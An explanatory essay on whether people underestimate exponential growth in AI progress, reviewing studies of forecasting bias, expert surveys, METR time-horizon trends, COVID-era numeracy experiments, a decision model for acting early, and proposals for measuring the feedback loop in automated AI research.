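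Code is an especially poor measure of research progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cover the same Anthropic paper, yet their headlines give different shares. Both report that people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes. Under Amdahl's law, the rule behind Newman's estimates, the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others, so eight times as much code brings much less than eight times the progress if people still have to review it.

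Anthropic considers a future in which AI progress stalls, either because exponential trends turn out to be S-curves or because energy and chips run short. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since an S-curve also looks exponential early on.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which could produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, so efficiency rises by about 80 per cent. Making the first process a thousand times cheaper would still not quite double efficiency. The spurt continues only if AI also begins to improve the second process. AI systems tend to be strongest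 at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such problems, but they still fail at most complex debugging tasks.

For the same reason, an acceleration in AI research might not spread far beyond it. Software that keeps getting better at improving training algorithms won't necessarily become as good at running a hospital or judging which research questions are worth asking.

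Full automation is also different from acceleration, though people often treat them as the same. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Even if he is right, each successor might take longer to build than the last.

### Money, chips and politics

In reality the stock of computers would grow. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts investors, companies spend the money on computers, and more computers lead to better AI. This second loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, and it also eases the shortage of experiments. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth likely if AI automates research while companies keep adding computers. But this loop depends on factories and power stations, so each cycle takes much longer than changing a program. Cunningham and colleagues also mention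 that investment in AI could grow faster than the economy that has to pay for it.

People can also slow AI progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to reporting in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Eth and Davidson imagine a more regular pattern, like the response to COVID-19, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. If people slowed AI research whenever it seemed too fast and removed the barriers whenever it seemed too slow, they could keep growth close to exponential even if *r* were well above 1. This would be negative feedback, but it could come too late. With an *r* of 3 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings of software would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, so a government that took three months to respond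 would be reacting to software that was far out of date.

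## Have people underestimated AI progress, and is this bias the cause?

AI systems have often passed tests sooner than forecasters expected, although some well-known forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. Exponential growth bias could explain the low forecasts, which resemble the mistakes people make about compound interest. But forecasters may also have expected progress to slow, missed the latest results, or doubted that a test measured anything useful.

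Meikle (2018) tried to connect the growth bias directly to AI in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation in business administration. Meikle ran six studies with Americans recruited through an online platform for paid tasks.

### What laypeople thought in 2017

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people in what year computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or had already done it. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of them.

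| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Correctly identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Most participants thought each of these achievements was still in the future. They evidently did not know what computers could do, but that doesn't show they misjudged compounding. A person needed to have read the news to know that a computer had beaten professional poker players earlier that year. Some of the tasks were also loosely worded. The question about cancer set no standard of accuracy, so someone who imagined a system that hospitals rely on every day could reasonably give a later year.

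Meikle tested the growth bias by asking 455 people to guess the future balance of a $1 bank deposit that earned yearly interest at one of six rates between 10 and 500 per cent. At 10 per cent interest, 61 per cent of participants guessed too low for year 20 and 79 per cent for year 40. At 50 per cent interest, nearly everyone guessed too low for both years. These results agree with earlier experiments on savings. But Meikle did not compare each person's answers about interest with their answers about AI, so we can't tell whether the people who misjudged interest were also the ones who gave late dates for AI.

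If the growth bias made laypeople underestimate AI, they should expect human-level AI later than experts do. Meikle tested this with 388 laypeople, using questions that other researchers had put to AI experts between 2009 and 2013. The laypeople gave earlier dates, the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. Their median year for a 50 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, while the experts' was 2045. For a computer that could pass as a person in an hour of written conversation, the laypeople said 2030 and the experts 2040. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered several years earlier, and the experts may be the ones who are wrong.

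### Growth that people would rather not see

Meikle also studied motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would prefer. He divided 802 people into two groups. People in one group chose from a list to say whether humans or computers are more intelligent, and by how many times, and how much more intelligent computers become each year. He then calculated what their answers implied after fifty years and asked how much they agreed with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who answered that humans were a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50 per cent a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans.

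Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees, a small but statistically significant difference. Both averages are just above the middle of the scale, so people leaned slightly towards accepting even the less welcome conclusion.

The gap was wider, at 4.31 against 4.89, among the 318 people who chose a growth rate of 50 per cent or more. This is the better comparison because at 1 per cent a year, computers improve by only about 64 per cent in fifty years, so a participant who thought humans were far ahead would have seen nothing disturbing in the result. At 50 per cent or more, computers overtake humans within that time from every starting point on the list.

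Dislike of the conclusion could explain the gap, but people may also have found it harder to compare a computer with a human than with a chimpanzee. Meikle acknowledges that participants may not have thought of the two kinds of intelligence as lying on one scale. The smallest difference on his list was a hundredfold, so anyone who thought humans and computers were about equal had to pick a number they didn't believe. Participants also chose a growth rate without saying it would last for fifty years. Someone can think computers improve by 50 per cent a year and still expect them to slow down later.

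In another study, 639 people rated statements such as the claim that computers and robots will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for versions that added a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for versions that added an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Some people may have agreed with the prediction about machines but doubted that it would lead to mass unemployment, though the pleasant versions also added a claim and agreement barely changed.

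Meikle's last study tested whether dislike makes the growth bias worse. He told 909 people that computers would either help with or take over a growing number of American jobs. The number rose by 50,000 a year, by 10 per cent a year or by 50 per cent a year, and participants rated how much they agreed that computers would help with or take over essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055 respectively. They agreed less when the consequences were bad (3.48 against 4.09) and less for the fastest growth than for the slowest (3.63 against 3.99). Meikle had predicted that dislike would change the effect of the growth rate, but it did not do so significantly. He thinks the sample may have been too small.

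The lower agreement with the fast-growth claim is not evidence of bias either. Anything that happens by 2055 will also have happened by 4516, so an unbiased person should also find the claim about 4516 at least as likely.

Meikle and Bonner returned to both biases in a later article with two experiments, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). A University of Kansas news release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, reports that they recruited several hundred Americans and found that people rejected unwelcome implications of growth rates, even when they had predicted those rates themselves. To support the headline's strong claim that the bias causes the underestimation, researchers would need to show that people with a stronger growth bias underestimate AI more, or that correcting the bias changes what they expect of AI. The release also illustrates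 how hard such sums are, since it values a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion, when the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their median answers in 2023 and found them about right, with six milestones forecast too early and six too late. The researchers had even named 2023 as the year AI would write a high-school history essay.

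Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers. By Alexander's count, nine of the 32 milestones had happened either before the survey or since, all earlier than the median forecast. No forecast could yet have turned out too early, because the first median date was 2024, so this count alone doesn't show a bias. The experts had also given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early, which is better evidence of a real error. If they had judged these chances well, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have happened that early. The eight were not independent, though, since ChatGPT alone reached five milestones when OpenAI released it three months after the survey.

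The researchers in 2022 also made the mistake that Meikle found among laypeople. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, although an AI system had reached that level in 2019, the year the 2016 group had predicted. Exponential growth bias can't explain why an expert would predict something that had already happened three years earlier.

Alexander suggests that people who haven't worked out a forecast choose a delay that sounds reasonable. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. Someone who always answers "in six years" will look perceptive when the event is six years away but foolish when it is three months away. The 2016 researchers also gave a median date of 2061 for human-level AI under one wording of the question and 2138 under another. It is very unlikely that they got these answers by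 extending a curve, even badly.

### Contests and panels

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). One of them, MATH, consists of mathematics contest problems. The best score was then 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected 21 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. The score reached 50.3 per cent in 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called this progress much faster than predicted.

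Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he had talked to, himself included, had also underestimated progress. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the contest software had limited how wide a range people could give, but thought the MATH result would have been a surprise even without the limit. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for mid-2023 and did much better. The MATH result was slightly below the middle of his range, and the result on MMLU, the other main benchmark and a multiple-choice exam, was somewhat above the middle.

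An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that people in a tournament with prize money on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence that people expected more AI progress than occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 survey that included a question about the best score AI would reach on a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Institute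 concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

A reader pointed out that this version of the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two. The forecast was still far too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a second example. It reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May,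 before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

People who follow AI closely have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

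| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
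| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the benchmarks, these forecasters were close twice, too high once and too low twice. They underestimated revenue the most. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey had given them a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect", which fits much of this record but not the 2016 survey or all of the forecasts for 2025.

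### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Alexander judged that neither had happened by 2023.

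For his dissertation, Meikle also asked Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90 per cent of the miles in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from a hundred laypeople was 2055. Meikle cited the gap as a sign that laypeople didn't realise how soon the change would come, but 2025 has passed and people still drive most of those miles.

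The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and then rapidly becoming more capable. It may prove too fast, but its central events are not yet due. Epoch AI mentions that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, at one point gave about 2031 as his median date for human-level AI, so the scenario was faster than what he considered most likely. The group behind the scenario reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier.

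### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Some researchers have argued from the data that AI progress is already flattening. METR had reported that the time horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection was far in the future.

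The S-curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential curve, but the two curves were fitted differently. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the minutes themselves, so its fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. If a curve is 100 per cent too high for a model with a two-minute time horizon, the squared error is 4. If it is 20 per cent too high for a model with a 160-minute time horizon, the squared error is 1,024. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

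Later measurements have exceeded the ceiling implied by this S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from that August. The curve's height at its June inflection should lie between the two, so its ceiling should be at most 428 minutes, or about seven hours. METR has since estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 16 hours or more for the early Claude Mythos. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and corrected its calculations since Ge and colleagues took their data, but those changes can't easily explain such a wide gap.

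The exponential forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about seven hours for March 2026, when METR tested the early version of Claude Mythos.

METR warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The new figure for Claude Mythos is good evidence that its time horizon is well above seven hours, but not of how quickly the time horizon is now growing. The 80 per cent time horizon is easier to measure with the same tasks because it is shorter, and it doubled from 1.5 to 3.1 hours with Claude Mythos.

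Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which these measurements do not refute. In it, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. When one component levels off, another can keep the product rising, so growth can look exponential as long as new components arrive. In the fitted model, basic ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. After that, progress flattens unless someone finds another improvement as large as reasoning.

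The forecasts from this model and from METR's exponential curve are nearly the same until early July 2026, so results from the spring can't show which is more accurate. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also too early, and METR does not consider them robust. To test the predicted plateau, METR would need to measure later models on longer tasks. Even if a plateau appeared, the measurements would not show its cause, and a new breakthrough could hide the fact that an older component had levelled off.

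Ge and colleagues calculated the exponential curve correctly and gave a reason to expect something else, so they did not make the mistake that people make about savings accounts. Their first curve proved wrong when later models passed its ceiling. Someone who had found a bias in their thinking would still have needed those measurements to know that the curve was wrong.

### Why the low forecasts were low

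Exponential growth bias is a weak explanation for the forecasts of MATH scores. The forecasters expected accelerating rather than linear progress, with the score multiplying by about 1.5 from 2023 to 2024 and by about 1.7 from 2024 to 2025, but they were wrong about how soon it would come. A percentage score also can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100. The only MATH results available at the time came from older models that did not reason step by step, and a better technique can raise scores far more than the earlier trend would suggest. More money than expected also went into AI.

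The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more revealing, because that measure has no upper limit. The median expert's forecast for December 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. That matches exponential growth with a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original, slower estimate. If the experts used that rate, they were wrong about the speed of progress, not about how compounding works.

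The same panel expected progress to slow sharply over longer periods. The median expert expected that by 2030 a system would probably complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. If the time horizon instead grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030, it would double only about once every three years. This looks like trend damping. However, an expert who gives a 50 per cent chance by 2030 may be averaging over futures in which progress continues or stops, as damped forecasts of business series do. The two medians may also come from different people. The damping could be a mistake or a reasonable allowance for things that might go wrong, and only later results can show which.

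Meikle's studies give some evidence for motivated reasoning, but the forecasting record gives little. Of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, three quarters gave advanced AI more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, so they were hardly avoiding unpleasant conclusions. They underestimated revenue more than anything else in the table, and rising revenue is not obviously frightening. Preferences can also make people overestimate how fast progress will be. Meikle suggests that AI experts may be too optimistic because many of them work on the problems they are asked about.

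Some low forecasts probably come from caution. A forecaster may avoid extreme numbers, or allow for obstacles outside the technology. Some people whose forecasts for Cybench were too low thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, which might suggest that their systems were dangerous. Someone who reasons this way could be right about what AI can do and still forecast too low a score.

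People who doubt benchmarks may not be underestimating progress at all. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take several decades. The two differ mainly in how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. The problems in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Erdil could forecast every score in the table correctly and still think human-level AI is decades away.

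### A biased forecaster can still be right

Even if psychologists proved that everyone who expects AI progress to flatten has a strong exponential growth bias, that would not show that progress will continue, because people can believe something true for a bad reason.

The discovery would change how much their opinion counts as evidence. Suppose a slowdown and continued growth are equally likely. A good forecaster predicts a slowdown in 80 per cent of the cases where one is coming and in 20 per cent of the cases where it isn't. Their prediction of a slowdown raises its probability from 50 to 80 per cent. If another forecaster predicts a slowdown every time, their prediction is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. It would fall below 50 only if the forecaster predicted slowdowns more often when none was coming than when one was, and a bias towards low numbers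 does not by itself have that effect.

A sceptic's argument also has to be checked separately from the sceptic's biases. Someone who says that a time horizon doubling every seven months will grow only tenfold in five years has made an arithmetic error, because it would grow about 380-fold. But if they argue that chips or new ideas will run short, testing how well they judge compound interest won't show whether they are right. People who expect a runaway may have biases too, such as an interest in the success of the companies they work for, and exposing those would not show that progress will stall.

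A record of low forecasts on similar questions can justify raising the next forecast, and is better evidence than a bias found in the laboratory. But the size of the correction has to depend on the question. Doubling the 421 forecasters' median would have given $32 billion for revenue, which was nearly right, but an impossible score of 176 per cent for SWE-bench. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 needed hardly any correction, because he had already learned from the year before.

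Even a consistent record of underestimates would not show that AI progress feeds on itself. The forecasters who were surprised in 2022 misjudged how much people would achieve with more money, more computers and new methods. Whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research depends on the returns to research effort and the supply of computers, which past forecasting errors do not measure.

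## What helps people judge a process that may run away?

In experiments, people estimate exponential growth much better when they work through it one doubling at a time, or when they are told how long the quantity takes to double instead of its percentage growth rate. But these methods only help with growth that continues at a known rate. Someone who doesn't know whether the growth will continue also has to decide how long they can safely wait to find out.

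### Warnings and smaller steps

In Study 2 of their coronavirus research, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each day from 17 to 23 March 2020. Half of them first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady rise, and that cases were doubling every three days. The guesses of those who read the sentences followed the true curve more closely than the other group's, but still showed some of the bias. Those readers also supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). The three sentences combined a warning about the bias with the doubling time, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

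In Study 3, everyone knew the doubling time. People who forecast the number of cases fifteen days ahead in five three-day steps gave final figures 173 per cent higher on average than people who forecast it in one step. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more (p = 0.024). The article gives significance levels for the changes in support but not their size.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. Both groups read that the United States had about 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April. One group was also told that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down intermediate results. This group's estimates were on average 142 per cent higher than the other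 group's.

The students then rated four measures against the virus from 1 to 10. Those who had received help rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher, but the groups did not differ significantly on closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time remote teaching. The result for contact restrictions is not very secure, because testing four measures makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. A common correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0125, and neither p-value for contact restrictions meets it (0.037 in one test and 0.013 in another).

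Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and concluded that 10 to 15 per cent of participants had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Careless answers don't cancel out here, because a guess can be too high by any amount but too low by at most the correct answer. The average of 173 per cent is therefore less reliable than it looks, although the German result suggests that the improvement itself is real.

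Five doublings of 50,000 give 1.6 million, the answer the German students were supposed to approach. The United States had fewer than half a million confirmed cases on 9 April because growth had slowed. A student who did the arithmetic correctly would have forecast more than three times the confirmed number.

### Doubling times and dates

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment with 459 Swiss students, who imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease. Cases grew either by 26 per cent a day, doubling every three days, or by 9 per cent a day, doubling about every eight. Each student saw either the percentage or the doubling time, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million cases.

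| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, percentages | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
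| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Giving people doubling times made their median estimate for fast growth 17 times as high, but it was still only a quarter of the correct figure. Asking for a date worked better, perhaps partly because the same mistake affects a date less. If cases double every three days, someone who counts nine doublings instead of ten gets half the correct number of cases, but misjudges the date the country reaches a million by only three days.

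In two cases the median student overestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it. Students who saw percentages thought slowing the disease would gain 60 days, when the correct figure was 50. Those who saw doubling times slightly overestimated slow growth, probably because eight days doesn't divide evenly into 30 and they rounded up to four doublings, which gives about 15,600 cases.

Students applied their understanding of growth poorly when they estimated the benefit of slowing it. Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the gap between that student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. The two should be equal. When students estimated the cases avoided first, each extra 1,000 cases in the gap was associated with an estimate only about 370 cases higher in the group that saw percentages, and 140 in the group that saw doubling times. When students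 made both forecasts first, the figures were 690 and 810. Forecasting both outcomes first therefore seems to help people judge a measure that would slow growth, although it makes their answers more consistent, not necessarily more accurate.

Knowing about the bias did not protect these students from it, so the doubling time in Study 2 of Lammers and colleagues probably helped more than the warning. Schonger and Sele recommend teaching the rule of 72, in which 72 divided by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Something that grows by 9 per cent a day therefore doubles in about eight days.

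### Graphs with a logarithmic scale

Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people are good at extending straight lines. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary linear scale, the distance from 100 to 200 is the same as from 200 to 300.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested how a graph's scale affects people's forecasts. In April 2020, they showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The average daily growth rate ranged from 31 to 38 per cent. Estimates on the logarithmic scale were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, and better than those on the linear scale for the two slowest. For faster epidemics, people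 mostly guessed too low on both scales, and they did worst with a linear axis that went up to 10,000, which makes the early rise look almost flat. Graphs that compare a new outbreak with a much larger one also flatten the early rise.

The daily growth rate fell throughout each of these epidemics, so even the logarithmic curves bent downwards. Anyone who continued such a curve in a straight line would have guessed too high. The experiment therefore does not cleanly test whether people benefit from seeing exponential growth as a straight line.

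*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw coronavirus deaths on a logarithmic scale understood the past course of the pandemic less well and predicted its future less accurately than people who saw a linear scale. The two groups also held different views on policy. However, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

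Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggest that the results conflict because each scale suits a different task. They showed 95 Lithuanian students a graph of imaginary daily cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. When asked to read off a value, 86 per cent were right on the linear scale but only 42 per cent on the logarithmic one. When asked whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's, 60 per cent were right on the linear scale and 96 per cent on the logarithmic one.

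When the students predicted a number for a later day, they guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic one. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the same overestimates. They consider an overestimate preferable in an epidemic because noticing the growth matters more than the exact figure. Whether it is preferable depends on how people would respond, since an overestimate can lead to an expensive false alarm. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for Romano and colleagues' results, where the logarithmic scale made predictions worse as well. Hutzler and colleagues had explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, which could partly explain the difference.

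Leaving out graphs may be a simpler way to help people judge runaway growth. In a worldwide online experiment, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020, *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*) found that people underestimated the spread of COVID-19 less when they saw past cases as numbers instead of a graph. The bias was also larger in countries where the epidemic was further advanced, so living through exponential growth does not reliably correct it.

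We know little about whether any of these improvements last. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students the same questions before and after a two-slide lesson. Correct answers about Czech cases on the linear scale rose from 61 to 93 per cent. The correct number for the later day was 640, and the average guess rose from 414 to 615 among computer science students and from 282 to 406 among language students. But the students answered immediately after the lesson, about the same data, on graphs with extra labels and gridlines. No group took the test twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. Lammers and colleagues and the German replication also measured effects in the same session as the help.

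### When to call the crew

Someone who knows the doubling time still needs to know how long they can wait. Suppose that duckweed doubles every day and will cover a pond on day 48. The owner wants a crew there by then to clear it, and the crew needs five days' notice, so the owner has to call by day 43, when the weed covers 1/32 of the pond, or about 3 per cent. If the owner waits until day 47, when the weed covers half the pond, the crew will arrive four days after the pond is full.

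In general, the owner should call when the covered share of the pond reaches

2^(−L/d)

where *L* is the notice the crew needs and *d* is the doubling time. Infrequent checks add to *L*. An owner who looks at the pond only once a week may find slightly too little weed to act on and not look again for seven days. To be safe, *L* has to be 12 days instead of 5, and the owner must call at the first visit on which the weed covers more than about 0.02 per cent of the pond.

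Suppose instead that the weed may run out of nutrients and stop when it covers 10 per cent of the pond. On day 43 the owner can't tell whether this will happen. By day 45 they can, because weed that keeps growing will cover 12.5 per cent by then. But if they wait until day 45 to call the crew and the weed hasn't stopped, the crew will arrive on day 50, two days late.

Calling on day 43 wastes the crew's fee, *F*, if growth stops. Waiting costs the damage from the delay, *D*, if growth continues. If *s* is the chance that growth stops, calling on day 43 has the lower expected cost when

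s × F < (1 − s) × D

The table compares two ponds, using an assumed fee of $1,000. A two-day delay would cost $9,000 in the pond of valuable fish and $500 in the ornamental pond.

| Chance that growth stops | Expected waste from calling | Expected loss from waiting, fish pond | Expected loss from waiting, ornamental pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $7,200 | $400 |
| 60% | $600 | $3,600 | $200 |
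| 95% | $950 | $450 | $25 |

If there is a 60 per cent chance that growth stops, both owners would be right to say that it probably will. The owner of the fish pond should still call, but the owner of the ornamental pond should wait. Calling is worthwhile for the fish pond until the chance that growth stops passes 90 per cent, and for the ornamental pond until it passes 33 per cent. These thresholds are based on average losses, so an owner who would be ruined by losing the fish has reason to call even above 90 per cent.

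The owners can also ask the crew for different terms. If the crew lets customers cancel on day 45 for $100, a false alarm costs only $100, and even the owner of the ornamental pond should call unless the chance that growth stops is above 83 per cent. If the crew agrees to come at three days' notice, both owners can wait until day 45 and decide once they know whether the weed has stopped growing.

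### Measuring the loop in AI research

For AI that improves AI, nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that growth will stop or for the damage from a late response. Measurements could narrow the uncertainty, but progress on benchmarks is not enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number, which is the loop gain of AI research:

R = χ·a/σ

In the formula *R* = χ*a*/σ, *a* is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 6 per cent, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 4 per cent harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 6/4, or 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades. If better testing and integration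 let 80 per cent of the gain survive, *R* rises to 1.2 and the effects build up, although the AI system has become no better at research.

Adding staff or computers can produce rapid progress even when *R* is below 1, and when *R* is just above 1, the acceleration may at first be too slow to notice. The paper therefore recommends estimating the parts of *R* over successive development cycles. Researchers do not yet have direct estimates of these parts, and the values in the paper's scenarios are illustrative. Even a perfect measurement of *R* would not show when harm begins. In one scenario, *R* stays below 1, yet human-level AI arrives 2.7 years earlier because of feedback.

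Measuring a single company could also miss the loop, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but the combined *R* is 1.1.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, some of which could help estimate these quantities. Experiments comparing teams with and without AI would give information about *a*, especially if a company repeated them with each new model. Records of how often AI-generated code and analyses prove defective would give information about χ. The paper also proposes that companies track how much less computing power they need each year to reach a given level of performance. This reduction measures progress directly, but extra human effort could increase it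 too.

Some of the data would be commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Other metrics cover human oversight, including how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

Companies already publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development as of August 2026. This figure measures automation, but to estimate the loop gain we would also need to know how much sooner the next model arrives, or how much better it is, because of that automation.

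### Brakes and lead times for AI

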